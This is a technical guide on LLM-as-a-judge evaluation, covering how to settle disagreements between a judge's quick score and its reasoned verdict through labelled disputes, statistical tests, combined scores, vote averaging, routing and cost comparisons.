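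Surface features also depend on how a judge writes about a particular task, and Qi and colleagues found that they did not transfer between tasks. A regression fitted to Indeed's checks scored only 0.517 on SummEval. One fitted to FEVER scored 0.761 on Indeed's checks, while one fitted to those checks scored 0.855. The weights therefore need to be refitted for each new task.

The main limit is that consistent reasoning can be wrong. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. The judge had misread the evidence or misjudged a borderline claim, then reasoned consistently from that mistake. Qi and colleagues call such errors "undetectable by any post-hoc signal". That is true of signals taken from the judge's own text, but someone who rereads the evidence could still find them.

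### Comparing two answers

VERDI doesn't cover comparisons, so it can't score the running case. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does cover them, though it uses the method to train judges rather than to settle disputes. The method breaks the reasoning into claims and scores each one on whether the evidence supports it and whether it follows from earlier claims. No claim can score higher than the weakest claim it depends on, so sound later steps can't make up for a false premise.

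The method then asks whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, assuming the worst about anything the judge left out. For coding questions, Sun and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction-following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the running case is a coding question, and the reasoning establishes that B is more correct and A is clearer but doesn't mention the other two criteria. In the worst case, A wins both of those, and B's lead is

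0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.20

The judge's reasons therefore don't rule out A being better overall. If the judge had also shown that A and B tied on instruction-following and completeness, B's lead would be 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, and the verdict would follow. A user can do this check by hand after choosing weights that suit the task.

Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change a point that mattered to the comparison, then reran the judge. Before they trained it, Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that point in only 64.5% of cases, and in 34.0% it repeated a claim that was no longer true. In the running case, if the judge's reasoning cites a wrong date in A, the user can correct the date and rerun the judge. If the reasoning still cites the error, that criticism isn't based on the text of A.

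A flaw in the reasoning for B removes some of the support for B, but the user still needs a reason to choose A, because a judge can reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to compare two judges' reasons with reference judgements on three benchmarks. The judges reached the right verdict for unsound reasons at rates of 20.1% to 62.4%.

### Length and hedging

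Unusually long reasoning is a weak sign that a verdict may be wrong. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning length was 1.33 to 4.79 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped too much to identify individual wrong answers by length. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the pattern remained after adjusting for question difficulty.

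Length is much more informative on some tasks than on others. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports an AUROC of 0.965 on its best benchmark and cites earlier results of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. All of these results come from models answering questions. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge and measured only 0.561 on SummEval and 0.574 on FEVER.

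Hedging may tell the user a little more. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedging phrases such as "not sure" and checking phrases such as "let me verify" in the reasoning of seven models on multiple-choice questions. Their score is

hedging phrases / (checking phrases + 1)

so doubt counts for less if the model went on to check its work. The score had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length. Reasoning with no hedges led to the right answer 96.1% of the time, against about 80% for all answers. However, only a quarter of the responses had no hedges, and the share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user therefore has to compare a judge's hedging with its own usual habits.

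*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) points to the same conclusion, using a task closer to judging. Four models labelled teachers' remarks in maths lessons and gave a short reason for each label. The reasons for wrong labels were longer and about five times as likely to contain hedging. A classifier given only the words of the reasons predicted whether labels were right with an F1 of 0.83. That figure may be too high, because the models labelled the same remarks, and a random split could put reasons about one remark in both the training and test data.

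The absence of hedging in a final answer is much weaker evidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Words such as "wait" and "but" are also unreliable. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found them both before and after a model had settled on its answer, so a "wait" late in the reasoning may not mean the model is reconsidering.

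A user with access to log-probabilities can also look for low confidence within the reasoning itself. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Confident Liar* with two models debating how to score work against a rubric. Token confidence detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the model that built the argument, but only 0.634 for the model that audited it, whose role is closer to a judge's.

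### What only an outside check will find

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement in which some errors are visible in the reasoning and others are not. The task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, using "O" at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counted the O's line by line and chose answer B.

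| What the judge wrote | The facts | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| "MY DEAREST FRIEND" contains one "O" | It contains none | Count the letters in the answer |
| The counts for A add up to 23 | They add up to 26 | Redo the sum |
| B, with 20, has more than A, with 23 | 20 is less than 23 | Read the reasoning |

A judge that could run code counted 58 capital "O"s in A and 60 in B, and found that only A was entirely in capitals, so A was the right choice. Correcting the sum and the comparison would also have put A ahead, but the user would still have believed that both answers failed the 40-letter requirement. To find that both passed, the judge had to count the letters in the answers themselves.

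A judge given a code tool may need training to use it well. The tool barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on comparisons with checkable answers (65.5% without it, 65.7% with it) and lowered its accuracy on an instruction-following test from 61.3% to 52.5%. After Xu and colleagues trained the model to use the tool, it scored 75.7% on the comparisons and 68.9% on the instruction-following test. In a separate comparison with the same training data, judges trained with code did better on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on chat and safety than judges trained without it.

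It may be safer to run the check separately and give the judge the result. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does this. One prompt instructs a model to write and run tests for a program, another instructs it to check a mathematical answer with code, and a final prompt gives the judge both answers and the results.

In code review, running the program can settle objections that sound plausible. When Jin and Chen's judges wrongly rejected correct programs, 48.2% of their reasons were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would make the program fail. The user can ask the judge for such an input and run the program on it. Another 14.1% of the reasons relied on an invented requirement, which the user can spot by rereading the specification.

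Jin and Chen automated a similar check by having the judge propose a fix for each program it rejected, then running the original and the fixed version on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or made the program fail. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average rate of wrong rejections across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. A user without a good set of tests should expect a smaller gain, because Jin and Chen used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs were bound to pass. Weak tests can also let faulty programs through. GPT-4o accepted 1.8% of the faulty HumanEval programs after the check and none before it.

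## Settling disagreements with labelled cases, combined scores and routing

A user can settle a single disagreement by running a program or looking up a date, but needs a rule when the judge produces hundreds of them. Published results can only suggest a rule, because they come from other judges, prompts and tasks. To find one that fits, the user has to label some of the cases where their own judge's snap score and reasoned verdict disagree.

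### Labelling the disputes

1. Run the judge both ways on a random sample of real items, with the answers in both orders.
2. Collect the disagreement set: the items on which the snap score and the reasoned verdict point to different answers. Keep ties separate.
3. Draw a random sample from that set, and ask someone who has seen neither signal nor the judge's reasoning to decide which answer is better.
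4. Note each item's task, such as code or refusals, before looking at the results.
5. Count how many disputes each signal wins, for each task and overall.

When the two signals agree, both are right or both are wrong, so labelling those items can't show which signal is better. If 15% of items are disputed, labelling 100 of them is as informative for this comparison as labelling about 670 random items. A few dozen agreed items are still worth labelling, because only they can reveal errors that both signals share.

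The labeller shouldn't see the judge's reasoning, because a wrong verdict can be better argued than the right one, as in the earlier dispute over tuning forks.

People make mistakes too. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight people who had rated pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, with ties allowed. Each rater matched the majority of the others on only 50% to 61% of the pairs. Random labelling errors pull the count towards an even split. If q is the share of disputes the reasoned verdict really wins and e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

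observed share = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If q = 0.70 and one label in ten is wrong, the user would observe 0.66. A second labeller on part of the sample gives a rough estimate of the label error rate, e.

### What 65 wins in 100 disputes shows

Suppose the reasoned verdict wins 65 of 100 labelled disputes. The 95% interval for its true share is approximately

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.65 ± 0.093

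or 56% to 74%. The reasoned verdict is very probably the better signal on these items, but a user who always follows it will still lose between a quarter and nearly half of the disputes.

The sign test checks whether the lead could be luck by calculating how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. For 65–35, that is 0.35% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. For 13–7, the same share in only 20 disputes, it is 26%, so the user has learned very little.

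The number of labels needed depends on how lopsided the disputes are. This table shows roughly how many are needed for the sign test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

| True share won by the better signal | Labelled disputes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

The user should decide in advance how many cases to label, because checking after every label and stopping at the first significant result makes a false finding much more likely.

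When the two signals are right about equally often on disputed items, it may not be worth finding out which is better. If 15% of items are disputed, and one signal is right on 55% of them and the other on 45%, choosing the wrong signal lowers overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, by the disagreement formula given earlier. Few users would label 780 disputes to avoid that loss.

### When tasks point in opposite directions

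The 65–35 result could be made up of two very different ones:

| Task | Reasoned verdict wins | Snap score wins | Chance of so uneven a split from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50 | 10 | Far below 0.1% |
| Refusals | 15 | 25 | 15% |
| Both | 65 | 35 | 0.35% |

A user who followed the pooled result would side with the reasoned verdict on refusals, where it was wrong in 25 of 40 disputes. Using the reasoned verdict for code and the snap score for refusals would have settled 75 of the 100 disputes correctly instead of 65. The result for refusals could still be chance, so the next cases to label should be refusals.

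*SLMJury* reports a case of this. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy was nearly the same when it was limited to 10 tokens (87.56%) as when it had room to reason (87.81%). But on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%. When the two verdicts disagree on this test, the reasoned one must be right at least 84% of the time. Reasoning also gained 11.63 points on the general-knowledge and common-sense tasks as a group, so for the overall figures to be this close, the quick verdict must have done better on other tasks.

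*SLMJury* tested 13 judges both ways. Eight did better on maths with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general tasks with reasoned verdicts. This reverses the pattern in most of the studies described earlier, where reasoning helped most in maths. It is probably because these judges were given the correct answer and the quick prompt told them to look only at the student's final answer, and matching two numbers takes little reasoning. A rule such as "trust reasoning in maths", taken from another study, would have been wrong for most of these judges.

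Splitting the results by task can produce false differences. With ten tasks and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one task will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. It is safer to choose a few broad tasks beforehand and confirm any surprising result on new labels.

### Combining the two scores

Counting wins treats a snap score of 0.55 and one of 0.90 alike. A combined score takes their size into account. The usual method works with log-odds:

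log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the running case, the snap score of 0.90 on A has log-odds of +2.20, and the post-reasoning score of 0.03 on A has log-odds of −3.48. Several reasonable ways of combining them give different results.

| Method | Calculation | Combined probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.90 + 0.03) / 2 | 0.465 |
| Average the log-odds | (2.20 − 3.48) / 2 = −0.64 | 0.35 |
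| Add the log-odds | 2.20 − 3.48 = −1.28 | 0.22 |
| Weight the log-odds by 1.0 and 0.4 | 2.20 − 0.4 × 3.48 = 0.81 | 0.69 |

The first three favour B and the last favours A. In general, A wins whenever the weight on the post-reasoning score is less than 63% of the weight on the snap score. Nothing in the two scores shows which weights are right, so the user has to fit them to labelled cases with a logistic regression:

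log-odds of A = b + w₁ × (snap log-odds) + w₂ × (post-reasoning log-odds)

Fitting the regression gives the values of b, w₁ and w₂ that make the labels most probable. In a comparison, b mainly corrects for a preference for the first position, so it should be close to zero if the user has averaged both orders.

A weight below 1 corrects overconfidence, as the temperatures described earlier do. A weight of 0.4 is the same as dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.5, and on its own would reduce the judge's 0.97 on B to 0.80. The post-reasoning score will probably get a low weight, because the verdict token often just repeats a conclusion the judge has already written.

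Extreme values can also outweigh the other signal. When Xu made a fact-checking judge answer with a single letter, the letters for the other verdicts had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. Log-odds of −24 would contribute −9.6 even at a weight of 0.4, more than four times the size of the snap score's +2.20. A simple precaution is to cap log-odds at about ±5 (probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%) before fitting.

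The regression also has to allow for shared errors. Both scores come from the same model, so its gaps in knowledge and irrelevant details in the prompt can affect both. Suppose both scores give A a probability of 0.90. Adding their log-odds gives 0.988, which would be correct if the scores were independent evidence, but the right answer would still be 0.90 if the second score just repeated the first. Fitting both weights together on the same labels finds where the judge falls between these two cases, which fitting each score separately can't do.

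Shared errors limit how accurate any combination of the two verdicts can be. The section on faithfulness used error rates of 20% for the snap verdict and 15% for the reasoned one. If the errors are independent, both verdicts are wrong on 3% of items, so a rule that settled every disagreement correctly would reach 97% accuracy. If both are wrong on 10% of items, the same rule would reach only 90%, five points better than the reasoned verdict alone.

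Signals that fail on different items are therefore more valuable. On HumanEval-X, for example, a set of programming problems in several languages, judges that give an explicit score do well on programs written by models, particularly if the judges are large. But they fail to tell a correct program from a copy with one tiny change. The log-probability of the program's own text separates those pairs consistently but does worse on the model-written programs. This log-probability isn't a snap score, because it measures how predictable the code is, not how likely a judge is to approve it. It could still be a third input to the regression.

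### Averaging the two modes

A plain average of the two probabilities needs no fitting and can work well in a strict filter. In the ten invented messages from the section on false alarms, unsafe messages 1 to 5 average 0.97, 0.945, 0.89, 0.71 and 0.68. Safe message 1, which the reasoning judge got badly wrong, averages 0.85, and the other four safe messages average below 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, the average classifies nine of the ten messages correctly, as the post-reasoning score did. With no false alarms allowed, it catches three of the five unsafe messages, as the snap score did. The post-reasoning score can add at most 0.5 to the average, so a lower snap score can still reduce the effect of a confident error after reasoning.

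Chegini and colleagues tested an equal-weight average of the snap and post-reasoning scores on hallucination detection with QwQ-32B. On CovidQA, at a 1% false-positive rate, the average caught 79.2% of hallucinated answers, compared with 70.6% for the post-reasoning score and 26.6% for the snap score. They report that the average matched or beat the better of the two scores across the hallucination benchmarks, both in accuracy and in recall at that false-positive rate.

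Their results on safety are less encouraging. The table gives averages over nine safety benchmarks for the five general-purpose models.

| Model | Recall at 1% false positives without reasoning | With reasoning | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
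| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging had the highest accuracy for three of the five models, but it lowered recall for two and raised it by at most 1.3 points for the other three. A safety filter with a 1% limit therefore gains little from averaging, which also requires generating the reasoning. The snap score alone is the better starting point unless the user's own labels show otherwise.

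### Averaging several reasoned verdicts

A user can also make the reasoned verdict more reliable before combining it with other scores. Dadkhahi and colleagues at Google had judges reason several times about each pair, showing the two answers in each order half the time, and vote for the first answer, the second or a tie. They found that weighting the votes by probability added little, because after reasoning a judge nearly always puts almost all its probability on one verdict. But a simple majority vote treats a 5–4 split the same as a 9–0 one.

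Their method uses all the counts. If a judge casts c₊ votes for A and c₋ for B, the margin is

s = ½ ln[(c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1)]

A second quantity, ln[(c₀ + 1)/(n + 1)], measures how many of the n votes were ties. Three parameters, fitted to labelled pairs, turn these two quantities into probabilities for A, B and a tie.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 votes per pair, the fitted method was right on 72.3% of maths pairs from RewardBench 2, compared with 63.5% for a majority vote. On factual questions, it was right on 56.6%, compared with 42.4% for the majority vote. When the number of votes rose from 4 to 12, the fitted method improved on all eight test sets, while the majority vote got worse on six of them. Most of the gains levelled off beyond about 12 votes.

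The fitted method is better than a majority vote at picking a winner only when the votes or labels include ties. Without ties, both methods choose the answer with more votes, so the fitted method is no more accurate, though its probability is still more useful than a verdict alone.

In the running case, one vote for A and nine for B give A a probability of (1 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.17 before any fitting, which replaces the 0.03 from a single chain of thought. The average of the two probabilities is now 0.53 and the average of the log-odds gives 0.57, so both equal-weight rules change from B to A. The formula causes this change, without any new evidence for A. Ten votes can never give a probability below 1/12, so the reasoning side looks less certain than it would with a token probability. Fitted weights, unlike equal weights, would correct for that.

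Fitting requires few labels. Dadkhahi and colleagues got most of the benefit from 60 to 80 labelled pairs, and using more than 100 hardly helped. The regression for combining two scores also has three parameters, so a similar number is a reasonable first target, though fitting will require more if the two scores nearly always agree.

The fit may not carry over to another task or prompt. Parameters fitted to Chinese-to-English translation worked well for English-to-German, but those fitted to English-to-German usually made results worse for Chinese-to-English. Small wording changes to one prompt moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties from 12.4% to 37.6%. After any change of task or prompt, the user needs to collect new votes and fit the parameters again.

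### Reasoning only where it helps

Routing means choosing for each item whether the judge should reason. It saves computation and can also improve accuracy, because reasoning makes some verdicts worse.

Gulati and Wunder value extra work on an item at +1 if it corrects an error, −1 if it spoils a right answer and 0 if it changes nothing. The best router therefore ranks items by the expected value of the extra work rather than by the chance that the first answer is wrong. For example, if a judge lacks a medical fact, its first answer will be wrong, but reasoning will not correct it.

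They also set a fair baseline: reasoning on a random 30% of items gains 30% of the full improvement. Reasoning on every item raises Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.66 points, so the baseline gain would be 1.7 points. A router has to beat that with the same amount of compute. Their own tests used grade-school maths and took a majority vote over several new solutions to the 10% of problems that looked most doubtful. Choosing those problems with a classifier trained on internal activity beat choosing at random for both models tested, but it beat choosing by the judge's token score only for the model that was the weaker judge.

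RACER, the router that Zhang and colleagues built for judges, learns from items judged both ways. It maximises the expected share of right verdicts, subject to

average cost ≤ C

where a cost of 1 is one judgement with reasoning mode off. During training, RACER puts a price on computation and raises it whenever the average cost exceeds C. Suppose the price settles at 0.02 per unit and reasoning on an item takes 5 extra units. Reasoning is then worth buying only if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than 0.10. An item on which reasoning would raise that chance from 0.80 to 0.95 qualifies, and one on which it would rise from 0.88 to 0.93 doesn't.

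RACER is also designed to handle material that differs from its training data. It gives more weight to the training items it does badly on. At the setting used in the main tests, an item it gets wrong counts about 2.7 times as much as one it gets right. It can also give extra weight to expensive items. When Zhang and colleagues trained a router on cheap items and tested it on more expensive ones, the version with this extra weighting stayed within budget but was less accurate.

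The clearest results are for a router that chooses between Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.32% | 1.00 |
| Reason at random | 73.01% | 2.44 |
| RACER with a budget of 2 | 79.37% | 2.05 |
| RACER with a budget of 3 | 80.87% | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.93% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 2, RACER was within a percentage point of the accuracy of reasoning on every case and used half the compute, though it slightly exceeded the budget. With a budget of 3, it was more accurate than reasoning on every case. For Qwen3-8B with a budget of 4, its accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 86.8% to 89% for three earlier routers.

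These results don't transfer directly to a snap score, because the RACER option that uses less compute still includes the short explanation mentioned earlier. RACER also learned from 40,000 labelled comparisons, far more than most users could collect.

Asking the judge whether it needs to reason is much simpler, but it failed. Zhang and colleagues gave the Qwen3 judges each comparison with reasoning off and asked for a yes or no. The 1.7B, 4B and 8B models answered yes 99.91%, 99.51% and 99.88% of the time, so accuracy and compute were practically the same as with reasoning always on. The question didn't mention compute, so it gave no reason to answer no.

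A user with a few hundred labels could instead route by the snap score, asking the judge to reason only when its confidence is below a threshold such as 0.80. In the running case, the judge's snap score is 0.90, so the user would pick A without getting a reasoned verdict and would not see the conflict. This is acceptable only if snap scores of 0.90 are usually right on the labelled cases, including those where the reasoned verdict differs.

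### A second judge or a human reader

If the snap score, the reasoned verdict and a second judge each have one vote, the second judge decides every dispute alone. The outcome therefore depends on its accuracy on disputed items, which tend to be harder than average. A judge from another model family is the better choice, because it's less likely to share the first judge's errors.

Adding judges of similar strength has helped little in published tests. *SLMJury* tried all ten panels of three from its five best judges, and voting added only 0.06 points. Letting three judges criticise and revise each other's verdicts over several rounds lowered accuracy in every configuration. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested judges on debate speeches, found that combining three weak judges improved results by 5 points, but combining strong ones did not help.

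Splitting one judge's work into several calls has raised its score in tests by the method's developers. Kalra and Tang (2025), in *VERDICT*, had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each of two answers, then judge using all four arguments. It scored 63.55% on JudgeBench, compared with 56.57% for GPT-4o alone. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 65.71% without these extra steps, so switching to a stronger judge may be simpler than using a more elaborate procedure.

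To compare costs, suppose input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens $5 per million. As in the earlier example, a prompt has 2,000 tokens, a direct verdict has 5 and a reasoned reply has 500. Suppose also that 15% of items are disputed, and that a person paid $40 an hour takes three minutes per comparison, which comes to $2 each.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Snap score only | $2 |
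| Routing, with reasoning on 30% of items | $2.80 |
| Reasoned verdict only | $4.50 |
| Both signals, combined | $6.50 |
| Both signals, with a second reasoning judge on disputes | $7.20 |
| Twelve reasoned verdicts per item | $54 |
| Both signals, with a human reader on disputes | $307 |

At these prices, routing saves less than $2 compared with reasoning every time, which would hardly justify the work of training a router. If the judge writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, reasoning every time costs $27 and routing costs $9.50, and the saving starts to matter in large runs.

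The human reader accounts for most of the total cost. Labelling 100 disputes to find a rule costs $200, and having a person settle all 150 costs $300. For a single run of 1,000 comparisons, it's simpler to settle all the disputes by hand, but finding a rule is worthwhile when the user will run the judge again.

Human review of disputes also leaves the shared errors untouched. Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

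remaining error rate = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

where π is the share of verdicts that are wrong, R is the share of those errors that the review covers and b is the share of items reviewed. In the earlier example, the reasoned verdict is wrong on 15% of items, and on two-thirds of those the snap verdict is wrong as well. Reviewing every dispute covers only a third of the errors, and the unreviewed verdicts are still wrong 0.15 × (2/3) / 0.85 = 11.8% of the time. A user with a fixed budget for human readers should reserve part of it for agreed items, chosen by low confidence or by inconsistent reasoning.

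### Choosing by purpose

Disagreements are hardest to settle when the judge supplies rewards for training, because the answers it scores change as the model learns. Weights fitted to early answers may be wrong for later ones. The model will also learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, including answers that both the snap score and the reasoned verdict overrate. The earlier finding that answer-only judges generally produced better models is a reason to start with the snap score, which also takes less compute.

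| Purpose | Starting point before any labels | What to measure on labelled cases | When to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict | The reasoned verdict for maths and code, after checking its stated reason; a human reader if an error would be serious | Share of disputes each signal wins on that task | Use a fitted combination once there are 60 to 80 labels |
| Ranking many answers | The mean rating without an explanation | Share of labelled pairs in the right order | Add the post-reasoning score if it improves the order |
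| Filtering with a strict limit on false alarms | The snap score | Recall at that limit, with about 1,000 labelled negatives | Use the average of both scores if its recall is higher, or the written verdicts if their false alarms are within the limit |
| Rewards for training | The snap score | Quality of the models that short training runs produce, as judged by people | Pay for reasoning if it produces a better model; label new disputes as the model changes |
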